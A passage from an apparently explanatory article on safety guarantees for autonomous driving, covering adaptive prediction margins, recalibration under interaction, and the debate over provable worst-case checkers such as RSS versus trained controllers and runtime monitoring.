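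where κ limits how much the errors can grow for each metre of change in the margin. With *r* = 6 m, *q* = 3.6 m and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 4.4 m. The extra 0.8 m covers the most that other road users' reactions could add to the errors.

One test simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. With a fixed margin of about 0.54 m, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the predicted area, although the target was 90%. The corrected method met the target, and its margin settled at about 0.78 m.

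The correction assumes that κ is known and that small changes in the car's driving have only small effects. A merge can easily violate the second assumption. A follower who is undecided about yielding could brake for the car, but accelerate if it arrived a fraction of a second later.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead recalibrate repeatedly, each time moving the margin only part of the way to its newly calculated value. In simulations with three interacting vehicles, a margin calculated once was too small 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibrating and retraining the forecaster brought that down to 7.1%, and collisions fell from 2.3% to zero. Without retraining, the margins began to shift again after more rounds. With two vehicles, the margin calculated once was so large that the vehicles sometimes got stuck.

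Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the car. *When Environments Shift* (2026) aims to keep the guarantee valid when traffic density, visibility or social norms differ from those in the recordings.

### The dispute over worst-case limits

Some critics think proofs address the wrong part of the problem. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require an exact measure of the car's uncertainty about things unlike any it had encountered, and Dietterich considers that impossible. He sees a practical way forward in large vision models that capture as much known variety as possible, along with continued monitoring after release.

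Another commenter doubts that a checker can be both safe and useful, because developers may have to restrict the car so much to make the checker's approvals provable that it can't drive well. The 700 m following distance is an example. Koopman and colleagues say that choosing a milder limit that usually holds "simply buries the problem".

Developers who rely mainly on training have a related argument, which is that a controller trained on varied traffic can treat reckless followers as rare, while a worst-case checker has to assume that any follower might be reckless. Tesla considers deterministic rules a poor fit for its network, and Apple's self-play researchers relied on varied simulated drivers without setting a worst-case limit for each.

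Defenders reply that everyone makes assumptions about other drivers, and that it is better to write them down. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua (2017), explains that he wanted RSS to start a discussion among carmakers and regulators. Mobileye describes the formulas as transparent and verifiable. Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, made a similar case in a presentation for NIST, the US standards agency. The LessWrong post's author regards slippery roads as a matter for ordinary engineering analysis, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title after the exchange with Dietterich.

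The two camps overlap, since Weast is also one of the three researchers who calculated the 700 m distance. As a remedy, their paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry highway or hills with possible ice, and proving safety separately for each. The car would keep short gaps on a dry road and switch to stricter limits when, for example, the temperature drops near freezing after rain. It would still be uncertain whether the car had chosen the right category.

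Monitoring the assumptions seems to work well for weather, which a car can often assess before it starts to merge. It helps less with the driver behind, whose acceleration is hard to detect early in the merge. By the time a monitor detects that the driver has broken an assumption, the car may have no safe action left.

Certification has a clearer advantage in audits, because a regulator can compare a checker's stated limits with recorded traffic before any car uses them, whereas a trained network has no corresponding limits to inspect. Neither approach does much to prevent a collision with a vehicle that the perception software has missed.

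Checking assumptions while the car drives can also be too strict to be practical. Prebet and colleagues originally planned to apply their shield only when the traffic matched their model's assumptions. The simulator departed from the model so often that this test would have switched the shield off in most situations, so they kept only the most safety-critical part of it.
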